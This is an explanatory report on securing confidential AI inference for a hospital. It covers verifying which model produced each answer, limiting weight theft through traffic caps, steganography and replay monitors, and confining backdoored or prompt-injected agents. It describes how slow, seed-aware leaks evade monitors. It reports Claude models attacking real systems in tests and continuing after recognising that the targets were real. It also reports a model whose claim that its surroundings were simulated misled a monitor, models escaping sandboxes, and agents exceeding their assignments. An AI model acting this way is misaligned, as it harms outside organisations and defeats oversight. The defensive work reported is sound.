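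The provider has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will pick. The hospital already holds the answers it received, so it can choose which ones to check afterwards. If the provider fails to supply a proof or a log for a chosen answer, the hospital should count that as a failed check.

Checking only a sample of answers also reduces the compute needed. Replaying an answer is three to five times as fast as generating it, so replaying 1% of answers adds roughly 0.2–0.3% to the compute used for generation. At FlashProve's overhead of 72 times, proving 1% of answers would add about 72%, which is a lot but no longer unreasonable for a sensitive service.

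### Choosing a method

| Method | Who needs the weights for the check | Extra cost | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The verifier | One reading pass per checked answer | Over enough tokens, that the stated model, settings and seed very probably produced the text |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | The verifier | The same, plus a few bytes per token | That the text is consistent with the stated model |
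| EigenAI | The committee's TEEs | Little, until someone challenges an answer | That the bytes are exactly right, if the TEEs and two-thirds of the deposits are honest |
| AFTUNE | A TEE at the provider | Hashing and storage, plus recomputing the chosen blocks | That the chosen blocks are right to within rounding |
| FlashProve | Only the provider | 72–94 times the cost of the answer | By default, that one token is right for the whole-number model |
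| Sable | Only the provider, but the weights must be public | 41–50 times the cost of the answer | That every token is right for the whole-number model |

The hospital's vendor keeps its weights secret, so the hospital can't use Sable or replay the computation on its own machines. FlashProve would fit, but it handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and a patient's record is usually much longer. That leaves replay inside a TEE. The hospital would pick 1% of its summaries at random for an attested machine to check. This machine, ideally run by someone other than the operator, would hash the vendor's weights, compare the hash with that of the audited model and run Token-DiFR. Its processor should come from a different manufacturer than the one in the operator's server, in case an attacker can forge attestation for one manufacturer's processors.

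## Limiting what a compromised inference server can leak

An attacker who controls the inference server may be more interested in stealing the vendor's weights than in changing the hospital's summaries. Encrypting the weights and restricting their key doesn't help once the attacker can run code inside the TEE, as happened at NEAR AI, because the weights are readable there. The operator can block every outbound connection except the one the server needs to send answers to customers.

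A language model often has several suitable next words. An attacker who controls the choice can hide information in answers that still read normally, and an accomplice can receive those answers as an ordinary customer. Security researchers call this steganography. Nobody can close this channel without switching off the service, but the vendor and operator can limit how much data it carries so that stealing a large model takes months or years.

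### Capping outbound traffic

The simplest defence relies on weights being very large and text being small. If the only cable out of the server room carries at most 100 gigabytes a day, an attacker can't take more than that, however completely they control the machines inside. The shortest possible theft is then:

days to steal the model = size of the weights ÷ permitted traffic per day

A model of one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) would take at least ten days.

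*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2024) explains how limiting outgoing traffic can make a model harder to steal. It is easier to enforce a traffic limit than to secure every program on a server. The operator can use a cable that is physically too slow for a quick theft, and split its signal so that several independent devices count the traffic. Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence even without such a guarantee.

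Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when the company released Claude Opus 4, reports using "preliminary" limits of this kind. It describes them as experimental and gives no figures. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make theft very difficult before detection, so they were apparently still too high for that. The limits had already required Anthropic to trace how data leaves its systems, which helps it notice unusual traffic.

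The limit can't be lower than the traffic customers need. Roy Rinberg of Harvard University estimates in *text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. If the limit were the only defense, an attacker who used the whole allowance could steal a model in about a day. A real theft would take longer, because the attacker would have to leave enough of the allowance for customers to avoid being noticed.

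A server with one customer is much easier to protect. Suppose that customer is a hospital that receives 2,000 summaries a day of three kilobytes each, or six megabytes in total. A daily outbound limit of 60 megabytes would leave ample room for busy days, and a one-terabyte model would still take about 45 years to steal.

Limits on outbound traffic protect small files less than large ones. Rinberg considers a team that uses a public model with a private adapter of 10 to 200 megabytes. At the team's normal 0.7 gigabytes of outbound traffic a day, the whole adapter could leak in 20 minutes to eight hours. If the vendor adapts its model for the hospital, the adapter needs a much tighter limit than the main weights.

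### Compressing the answers, and the weights

Compressing answers before they leave the server allows a lower limit on how much data it can send. A small model that nobody needs to protect runs on both sides of the cable and predicts each token, so the server sends only what the small model could not predict. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), this reduced real chatbot conversations to 18% of their size, and to about 10% when the small model had an adapter for the topic. At 10%, the one day in Rinberg's example becomes ten days.

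The same paper tests a more extreme scheme in which the large model sends only ten yes-or-no answers to questions from a smaller model, which then revises its own work. The scheme closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. Nobody has tested it on summaries, so the hospital shouldn't rely on it.

Thieves can also compress the weights they steal. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that the compressed weights don't have to run efficiently, because the thief can repair the model afterwards with further training. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and after retraining it lost only 1.6 percentage points on MMLU. A model with seven billion weights lost 22 points at about 1.5 bits per weight, though it had a twentieth of the retraining. Brown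 and colleagues suggest that larger models may compress 100-fold or more, based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, but they did not test how well those models worked.

They estimate the time for a theft through a public service as:

days = (model size × compression ratio) ÷ (output per customer per day × number of compromised accounts × share of output that can hide data)

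The table applies this formula to their example of a model with 1.8 trillion weights, 200,000 compromised accounts, and a tenth of the output available for hidden data.

| Average customer's daily output | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

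Brown and colleagues also assume that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day. Under that assumption, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from about 0.25% to 83% for the text-only service. The type of output matters even more than compression, so a vendor that offers images or speech should generate them on separate machines and let only text leave the servers that hold the language model.

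Changing the weights themselves has helped less. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Another proposal is to rearrange the weights regularly, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker can undo much of the rearrangement in a single layer, although rebuilding a whole model was far harder.

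### Using replay to limit hidden data

A traffic limit counts every outgoing bit as one that could carry stolen weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce the share of those bits that an attacker can use. The model, prompt and random seed almost completely determine the answer an uncompromised server would give, so a server that hides data in its answers has to change them somewhere.

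They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker's program on the server receives a random string of bits, which stands in for the weights.
2. The program writes an answer that is supposed to carry the string.
3. A "warden" compares the answer with the seed. If it flags the answer, the attacker loses.
4. Otherwise the accomplice tries to reconstruct the string from the answer, and wins only if every bit is right.

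A warden counts as secure if it rarely flags honest answers and no attacker wins noticeably more often than by guessing.

A separate verification server acts as the warden. The system logs every prompt, answer and seed, and the verification server replays a random sample with a trusted copy of the model. The security team investigates large discrepancies. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

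The limit on hidden data comes from counting the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position. If it would accept only one, the attacker has no choice and can send nothing. Two acceptable tokens can carry one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, and eight can carry three. For a whole answer:

hidden bits ≤ sum over all positions of log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

This holds whatever method the attacker uses. The verifier decides which tokens are acceptable using the Token-DiFR score, which measures how well the seed and ordinary rounding explain a token. It labels a token with a poor score "suspicious" if the model ranked it among its top few choices, and "dangerous" otherwise.

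Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with three to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real chatbot users. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity to carry information. For a one-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic:

without verification: 1,000 GB ÷ 1,000 GB per day = 1 day

with verification: 1,000 GB ÷ (0.5% × 1,000 GB per day) = 200 days

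These 200 days assume that the thief takes the weights at full size. With 16-fold compression, they shrink to twelve and a half.

The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%), but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). This rate is the share of honest tokens that the verifier classes as dangerous. At 1%, a 500-token summary would contain about five such tokens, while at 0.01% only about one summary in 20 would contain any. The paper's graphs show the rate in percent, which suggests that the abstract is missing a percent sign. An operator should still measure the rate on its own servers.

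### What the verification server depends on

The 200-day figure holds only under several conditions:

| Condition | What an attacker can do if it fails |
|---|---|
| The verifier runs its code honestly | Get answers with hidden data approved |
| The log matches what customers received | Log an honest answer and send a different one |
| Nobody can predict which answers the verifier will check | Hide data only in the others |
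| Neither the server nor the customer can influence the seed | Send information through the choice of seed |
| Answers are the only way out | Use another route, such as the timing of replies |

A trusted system has to generate the seed here, because the customer may be the thief's accomplice. This conflicts with the advice for checking the quality of answers, where the customer could safely choose the seed. Rinberg and colleagues' main threat model lets outside attackers choose seeds, but their appendix, which is the safer guide, rules this out because the guarantee would otherwise weaken sharply.

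Replay also checks an answer only after it has left, unless the operator holds each answer until it passes. If 10,000 servers each leaked a different ten-thousandth of the weights, the whole model could be stolen before anyone read the first alert. The operator therefore also needs the traffic limit, which slows the theft enough for the security team to respond.

### Combining weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the scores of many tokens into one decision. An alarm that reacts to a single odd token will eventually go off on an honest server, and a patient attacker can avoid tokens that look odd on their own. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a monitor that adds up evidence over many answers in a running score, which statisticians call an e-process.

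Counting mismatches between the served answer and the replay isn't enough, because 41–87% of honest answers in their tests contained at least one. But rounding mostly changes tokens in near-ties, so a mismatch where one candidate token was clearly ahead is more suspicious. The monitor therefore watches for seven events, each defined as a mismatch where the lead was at least a certain size. It works as follows:

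1. The operator collects 125 answers while the server is known to be honest, and uses them to set the seven sizes.
2. Another 125 honest answers show how often each event normally occurs. The monitor uses a cautious upper estimate of this rate, q.
3. Each event has an evidence score that starts at 1. After every new answer, the monitor multiplies the score by E = 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.
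4. The monitor averages the seven scores and raises the alarm if the average reaches 200.

The number λ controls how strongly the score reacts. The monitor sets it using earlier answers only, and never above 0.5 ÷ q. For q = 0.05, the maximum is 10:

event: E = 1 + 10 × (1 − 0.05) = 10.5

no event: E = 1 + 10 × (0 − 0.05) = 0.5

Each answer with an event multiplies the evidence score by 10.5, and each answer without one halves it. Three events in a row would take the score from 1 to about 1,158, while one event followed by four ordinary answers would leave it at about 0.66. If events occur in 5% of honest answers, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average.

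A score that starts at 1 and has no upward tendency has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add another 0.5% for the chance that the calibrated q is too low, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%.

The small calibration sample limits the monitor's sensitivity. Even if an event never occurs in 125 honest answers, the cautious estimate of its rate is still about 5.6%. A larger sample should make rare events count for more.

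### Results on four models

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor against two simulated attackers. One didn't know the seed, so its changes often fell where one candidate was clearly ahead. The other knew the seed, made changes only where rounding could plausibly explain them, and leaked at roughly 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04 bits per token. Each test stream contained 250 answers.

| Model | Attacker without the seed: median answers until alarm | With the seed, lowest rate: streams detected | Middle rate | Highest rate |
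|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor detected the attacker without the seed in every stream and never raised an alarm on honest traffic. The attacker with the seed mostly escaped detection on the last two models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and their honest answers contained more mismatches where one candidate was clearly ahead, which made the attacker harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design is the cause.

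Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues turned the earlier token classes into an alarm that went off at the first "dangerous" token. It went off in 98–100% of honest streams and missed the attacker without the seed every time, because that attacker used only tokens the model ranked highly. The false alarms are unsurprising because each honest stream contained about 50,000 tokens or more, so even the lower of the two published error rates, 0.01%, would produce about five or more false alarms per stream. This result is evidence against the simple alarm rule, which Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed, and does not weaken their limit on hidden data. Neither approach reliably detects an attacker who knows the seed and leaks slowly.

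The perfect record on honest traffic is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1,000 streams for each model were random reshufflings of the same 250 answers. The guarantee applies only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used in calibration, so the hospital's operator would have to recalibrate after a software update or when the hospital began sending a new kind of record. If the attacker was already active during calibration, the monitor would treat the leak as normal.

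Both simulated attackers also needed the service to return token probabilities along with the text. Withholding these probabilities blocks the tested attacks, though an attacker could still send data more slowly through the text alone. Withholding them also removes one of the better ways for customers to check which model they are using. The hospital loses little if it can rely on attestation that covers the weights.

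### What still gets out

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token. At about four bytes per token, 1,000 gigabytes of text a day is 250 billion tokens, which could hide just under one gigabyte of stolen data. Stealing a one-terabyte model at that rate would take almost three years, or about 66 days with 16-fold compression, and the attacker would have to tamper with every answer throughout. The vendor may have replaced the model by then.

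Short secrets can still leak quickly. At the same rate, a 256-bit encryption key fits into about 8,400 tokens, or 17 summaries of 500 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key. The software in the TEE should therefore erase the key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, although this doesn't help if the attacker has already read the key. A patient's 50-character name and diagnosis take up 400 bits and would fit into about 27 summaries.

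The accomplice still has to receive the answers. On a shared service, a customer account is enough, so Rinberg and colleagues recommend checking the identity of heavy users and blocking any outgoing message that doesn't answer a customer's request. If the server serves only the hospital, the accomplice needs access to the hospital's summaries.

An attacker can also do harm without moving the weights elsewhere. Redwood Research notes that someone who controls the data centre could run the model there for their own purposes.

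If someone steals the weights, a hidden mark in them might show where and when the theft happened. Brown and colleagues added such a mark to one layer in a tenth of a second, and it survived a short period of further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

The verification server is also a target, because it holds the weights and reads the prompts, and an attacker who controlled it could approve every leak. Rinberg and colleagues suggest protecting it with a TEE, giving it to a separate team, or running a version of the code from before the break-in. The verification server can be slower and simpler than the inference server, and its outbound connection can be far narrower, since it only has to report which answers failed.

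## Limiting a model that may itself misbehave

Suppose the hospital's server passes every check so far. The hardware is sound, auditors have approved the code, the weights match the vendor's hash, and a replay confirms that those weights produced each answer. The model can still do harm, because these checks establish which model is running but don't restrict what it does.

The risk grows if the hospital turns the model into an agent that can search records, send letters or book appointments. A doctor may notice a bad summary, but an agent could send a patient's file to the wrong address before anyone has checked its work.

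### Where the bad behaviour comes from

A model may misbehave because an attacker has planted a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Attackers can plant one by publishing documents that a developer later collects as training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while attacks with 100 failed. The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

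The planted behaviour was mild, since the models only wrote gibberish after the trigger. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous case. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model (four billion weights) produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. This took over 200 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents contained, but the attack still worked occasionally with about as much text as in those documents. Larger models were more vulnerable.

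The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests, so an evaluation bound to the model's hash could miss the backdoor.

An outsider can also hijack a sound model, as with the instructions hidden in a scanned referral letter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't mention that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Security researchers call the agent a "confused deputy", meaning a program that someone has tricked into using its authority for them.

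A model can also learn to misbehave in training, without any attacker. Developers often train agents by rewarding them for completed tasks, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model then behaved worse than it had before this training, breaking out of its sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted access) and attacking simulated outside systems. Anthropic also flagged over 10% of its regular training tasks for problems, including opportunities to cheat, when it froze changes to them for about a month in spring 2026.

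### Permissions outside the model

The hospital can refuse a harmful request even if it cannot tell which of these causes produced it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted whatever the cause of its behaviour, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The model can request an action, but a separate program called a reference monitor decides whether to allow it. In NIST's terms, the monitor is both the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) repeats the classic requirements for such a monitor: nothing can bypass it, it resists tampering, and it is simple enough for people to evaluate.

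A line in the prompt such as "never send records outside the hospital" doesn't meet these requirements, because it relies on the model to obey. A second language model is also a weak monitor. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that if a monitor refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%.

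The monitor also shouldn't rely on the model's explanation of its own actions. In September 2026, Anthropic tested one of its monitors, itself a language model, on the record of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. In its written reasoning, Claude repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when that reasoning was included and about 50% when it wasn't.

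### Narrowing what an agent can do

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) recommends combining several defences. Four matter most for the hospital's agent.

**Short-lived credentials.** *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) warns that an attacker can steal an agent's access token and use it elsewhere, and that a compromised helper agent with too much authority can do damage far beyond its task. Suppose the agent has to send one patient's discharge letter to the family doctor. Instead of giving it permanent access to the mail system, the monitor can issue a token that is valid for five minutes and covers only that letter and recipient. Having the monitor keep the token and attach it to the approved request is safer still, because the agent never holds it.

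An allowlist names what the agent may use, and the monitor refuses everything else. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) explains that a list of tools is not enough, because an agent that is allowed to send letters may not be allowed to send a particular letter to a particular address. The monitor therefore has to check the details of each call.

Christodorescu and colleagues show how narrow an agent's permissions can be. If a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the agent only needs permission to open that issue and write in its comment box. But each new request needs its own list of permissions. Writing these lists by hand is a lot of work, and a list that a model derives from the request may be wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats reliably translating ordinary language into enforceable rules as an open research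 problem.

Network allowlists are easier because they change less often. The hospital's agent might need to reach only the records system and the mail gateway. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Someone still has to check what each allowed item can do. In one of the 11 real attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses, the developer of a coding assistant had exempted a seemingly harmless command from approval, and an attacker could use it to send data out.

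**Separating instructions from data.** Processors can mark an area of memory as writable or executable but not both, so that data from outside can't run as a program. A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of tokens, so a sentence in a referral letter can have the same effect as an instruction from the doctor. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in marked passages, but persistent attackers have repeatedly defeated such training.

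Other designs enforce the separation outside the model. In CaMeL and FIDES, which Christodorescu and colleagues describe, the agent first writes a short program to complete the task, and ordinary software can then check where that program would send data. Another method, information flow control, labels data by its source and forbids, for example, anything labelled "patient record" from reaching an outside address. Because a model mixes everything it reads, each output has to carry the labels of all its inputs, and after a few documents the rules may block almost everything. Data can also contain useful instructions, such as a manual that explains how to operate a tool.

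**Approval of irreversible steps.** The monitor can hold a request to delete a record or change a prescription until a member of staff agrees. This check depends on that person's attention, and users sometimes approve requests they don't understand. The approval screen should therefore show the change or recipient taken directly from the request, rather than the model's description of it. The hospital should also ask for approval rarely, since staff who see a hundred routine requests a day will probably stop reading them.

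### Omega: checking requests before they leave

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that combines these limits with confidential computing. Omega runs many agents in one confidential VM and divides the VM into privilege levels, a feature of AMD's chips that prevents software at a lower level from reaching the memory of a higher one. Giving each agent its own confidential VM would be the simplest design, but in the paper's tests such a VM took about 18 seconds to start, and an AMD server can run only about 500 at once.

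| Level | What runs there |
|---|---|
| Highest | A small trusted monitor that records measurements of the other software and sets memory permissions |
| Middle | The orchestrator, which checks the agents' requests, and the software that handles storage, networking and the GPU |
| Lowest | The agents, each in its own sandbox, and the service that runs the model |

An agent has no direct network access. When it wants to use a tool or contact another agent, the following happens:

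1. The agent sends the request to the orchestrator.
2. A policy engine in the orchestrator compares the destination, the function and its arguments with the rules. The agent can't change these rules or skip the check.
3. If the rules require it, the engine asks the user for permission.
4. The orchestrator forwards an approved request, or returns an error to the agent.
5. It records the action and the decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

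A rule for the hospital's letter might be:

allow = server approved AND function is "send letter" AND recipient on list AND letters sent ≤ 1

The user also receives an attestation report that covers the agent, the model, the policy and the result. To save time, Omega reuses earlier measurements of parts that haven't changed.

Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack that use hidden instructions, including stealing data and repeating a purchase. The attacks succeeded in 90–100% of attempts without the policy and in none with it, although stopping one kind depended on the user refusing the altered request. These results are weaker than they seem because the researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules against them, and used mock tools. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model's response.

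Blocking the harmful request doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes its real task. The table shows how often each model made the correct tool call.

| Model | No attack | Attack without the policy | Attack with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The error message helps the model to recover, but an attacker could still disrupt the hospital's work without getting any data.

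The prototype also lacked the privilege levels that are supposed to protect the rules from a hostile agent, so Bodea and colleagues tested the rules without that protection. Omega doesn't cover physical attacks such as TEE.fail. Bodea and colleagues list attestation as the defense against backdoors in the model, but if the vendor's own release contains the backdoor, only the policy can limit the damage.

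### AEGIS: watching what the agent does

AEGIS, which *Attestation is All You Need* presented in November 2026, monitors agents on shared scientific supercomputers. Omega checks tool calls, while AEGIS checks system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file or connect to a network address, for example. It has four parts:

- The Constraint Manager turns the agent's task into limits on files, network addresses, tools, running time and data sharing. Users can write the limits, start from a template or have a language model draft them. AEGIS signs the limits and ties them to the agent's job, so that nobody can substitute looser ones.
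- The Attestation Engine runs on each machine and watches six kinds of system call from inside the kernel. Every second, it sends a signed record to the verifier.
- The Policy Verifier compares the record with the limits. It also looks across agents, and raises an alert if one agent writes to a file location and another soon reads from it.
- The Containment Enforcer acts through the cluster's job scheduler. Depending on the severity, it slows the agent, cuts it off from shared files, pauses it, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

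In a controlled study with only four attacks, AEGIS detected three without signatures, which are patterns of known malicious instructions. With signatures turned on, it also detected the fourth, in which a compromised tool returned hidden instructions. Signatures are off by default, and an attacker may be able to avoid them by rewording the instructions. AEGIS raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 42 harmless actions.

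On a real machine, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, typically after half a second. By then, 50 to 519 bytes had typically left. That is a tiny part of a genetics dataset but could contain a patient's name and diagnosis. AEGIS detects a violation after it has begun, so the hospital would still need a check like Omega's before any irreversible step.

AEGIS also assumes that the kernel, the monitoring program on each machine and the scheduler's control plane (the software that manages the cluster) are uncompromised, which is a strong assumption for a design described as zero trust. An attacker who controls the kernel could hide the agent's actions from the monitoring program, and one who controls the scheduler could ignore an order to stop the job. The assumption is reasonable for a research centre that runs its own cluster and worries about hijacked agents. The hospital distrusts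 its operator, so it would have to run the agent and the monitoring program in an attested VM, with the verifier elsewhere. Even then, an agent that broke into the VM's kernel could disable the monitoring program.

### Four tests that reached the real internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth incident. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional target to find hidden information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, built by an outside partner, had left the connection open.

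| Model | What it did | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, took user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | It continued to describe its surroundings as simulated |
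| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this incident in depth |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had received false information. In September it blamed the models as well, for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for risking real harm to complete a task. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from several points in the incident with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise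 a real system.

The incidents were also a failure of enforcement, because the ban on internet access was only written in the prompt and nothing blocked the traffic. Nobody had properly checked the connection beforehand, and no live monitor intervened, although each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic admits it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

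Better training reduces the problem, but isolation is still needed. In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. Both rates probably overstate how often this would happen in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke such actions.

Anthropic now asks partners that test its models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards to block internet access by default and verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to keep access keys outside the sandbox, confirm that the task can be solved, and run a live monitor that ends the exercise if the model leaves its permitted scope. The hospital could take most of these steps before it gives an agent real records.

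Even deliberate isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to a specific defect, a shared service with more network access than it needed, and disputes the conclusion some people draw from such cases that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently capable model. The diagnosis is fair, but designers have to find every such defect before the model does. They are more likely to succeed if the sandbox contains few services.

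### Harm within the rules

A model can also misuse access it was deliberately given. In another 2026 incident, testers at the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access as part of a test, and it used that access for unauthorised actions. Because the access was intentional, there was no barrier to repair.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents that share computer systems but have separate responsibilities. The agents sometimes exceed their assignments while staying within their technical permissions, even when no attacker is involved and they have a legitimate way to succeed. For example, an agent can raise the severity of its own incident to take a shared slot from another agent. The rules allow it to set that severity, so a permission check would not block it. The paper argues that organisations can't rewrite access rules for every task, so they rely on working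 procedures to cover what the rules leave out.

Harmless permissions can also become dangerous in combination, as *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out. One hospital agent might read records and save notes in a shared folder, while another emails files from that folder. Together they can send records out, which neither can do alone. An agent with no access to records might still be authorized to approve access for others.

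Better rules can deal with part of this. The hospital can review its agents' permissions together, label the files in the shared folder and limit how many messages an agent sends. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes that a component outside the model also examine the agent's intentions and plans, because a system call shows which file the agent opened but not why. Judging intentions probably requires another language model, which will make mistakes. That second model should therefore be able to refuse requests that the fixed rules allow, but never approve requests they forbid.

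Permission checks cannot catch a wrong dose in a letter sent to the right doctor. If the hospital wants only summaries, it can run the model without tools, credentials or any network access beyond the channel that returns its answers. A poisoned or hijacked model could still hide a little data in its text or write a false summary, so a doctor has to check the summary against the record before acting on it.

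## Combining the checks in one deployment

None of these checks is enough alone, so Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) calls for evidence about both the server and the files it loads before anyone releases a secret.

### From start-up to answer

Suppose the vendor runs its own key service, the hospital runs its own verifier, and the model is an agent that can send letters. The checks could run in this order:

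| Stage | Check | Who runs it | Withheld until it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | Code audit, reproducible build, public log entry | Outside auditors, the vendor and the hospital | A place among the reference values | Nobody approves the image |
| Start-up | Attestation of CPU, GPU, software and settings | The vendor's verifier | The key to the weights | The server has only an encrypted file |
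| Loading | Hash of the weights against the audited model's hash | Measured software in the TEE | The start of service | The software erases the weights and stops |
| Connection | Fresh attestation tied to this connection | The hospital's client software and verifier | Patient records | The client disconnects |
| Each action | Permissions and the outbound traffic limit | A monitor in the TEE, and network devices outside the host | Credentials and network access | The monitor refuses, or the devices block the traffic |
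| After the answer | Replay of a random 1% of summaries | An attested machine at another company | Renewal of the server's authorisation | The server stops when its authorisation expires |
| Before use | Comparison with the patient's record | A doctor | Entry in the patient's file | The doctor corrects or discards the summary |

When it connects, the hospital repeats much of the vendor's start-up check, because the vendor may have approved an image that the hospital would reject. Google Cloud offers software that checks the server at this point, before the customer's application sends an encrypted prompt. The client also has to rule out relay attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Sardar's team tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, and none prevented these attacks. That is another reason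 to exchange evidence after the TLS handshake.

Replay happens too late to stop a bad summary, so by itself it only raises an alarm. Microsoft treats every release of a secret as a lease that expires unless fresh evidence still matches the approved state. If the vendor includes recent replay results in that evidence, a server that keeps altering answers loses its authorisation. The rule should require more than one mismatch, since uncompromised servers also produce occasional mismatches.

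### Refusing by default

Each check should refuse access unless it gets a valid positive result. An attacker who controls the host can't forge NVIDIA's reply about a revoked certificate, but can stop the reply from arriving. If the verifier treats a missing reply as a pass, the attacker still gets access.

According to Microsoft, evidence enforces trust only if it controls something, such as where a job may run or which storage and credentials it gets. A warning in a log doesn't stop anyone. Miller describes such a failure in *Is private inference real yet?* (2026). In May 2026, every Phala model on a service called Redpill started from a development image that allowed the operator to log in remotely. The measurement covered the script that set up this access, so the evidence was available, but the servers still ran. A client that refused development images would not have sent them any data.

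Refusing by default makes outages more likely. Rose and colleagues warn that an attack on the policy decision point, or a hosting provider's mistake, could stop a whole organisation from working. They suggest running the enforcement components in several places. The hospital also needs a second attested server and a way to work without summaries, so that nobody is tempted to switch off the checks.

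With a one-hour lease, the server stops if the key service is down for much more than an hour. A one-day lease keeps it running through most outages, but also lets a compromised server run for up to a day after the vendor withdraws its approval.

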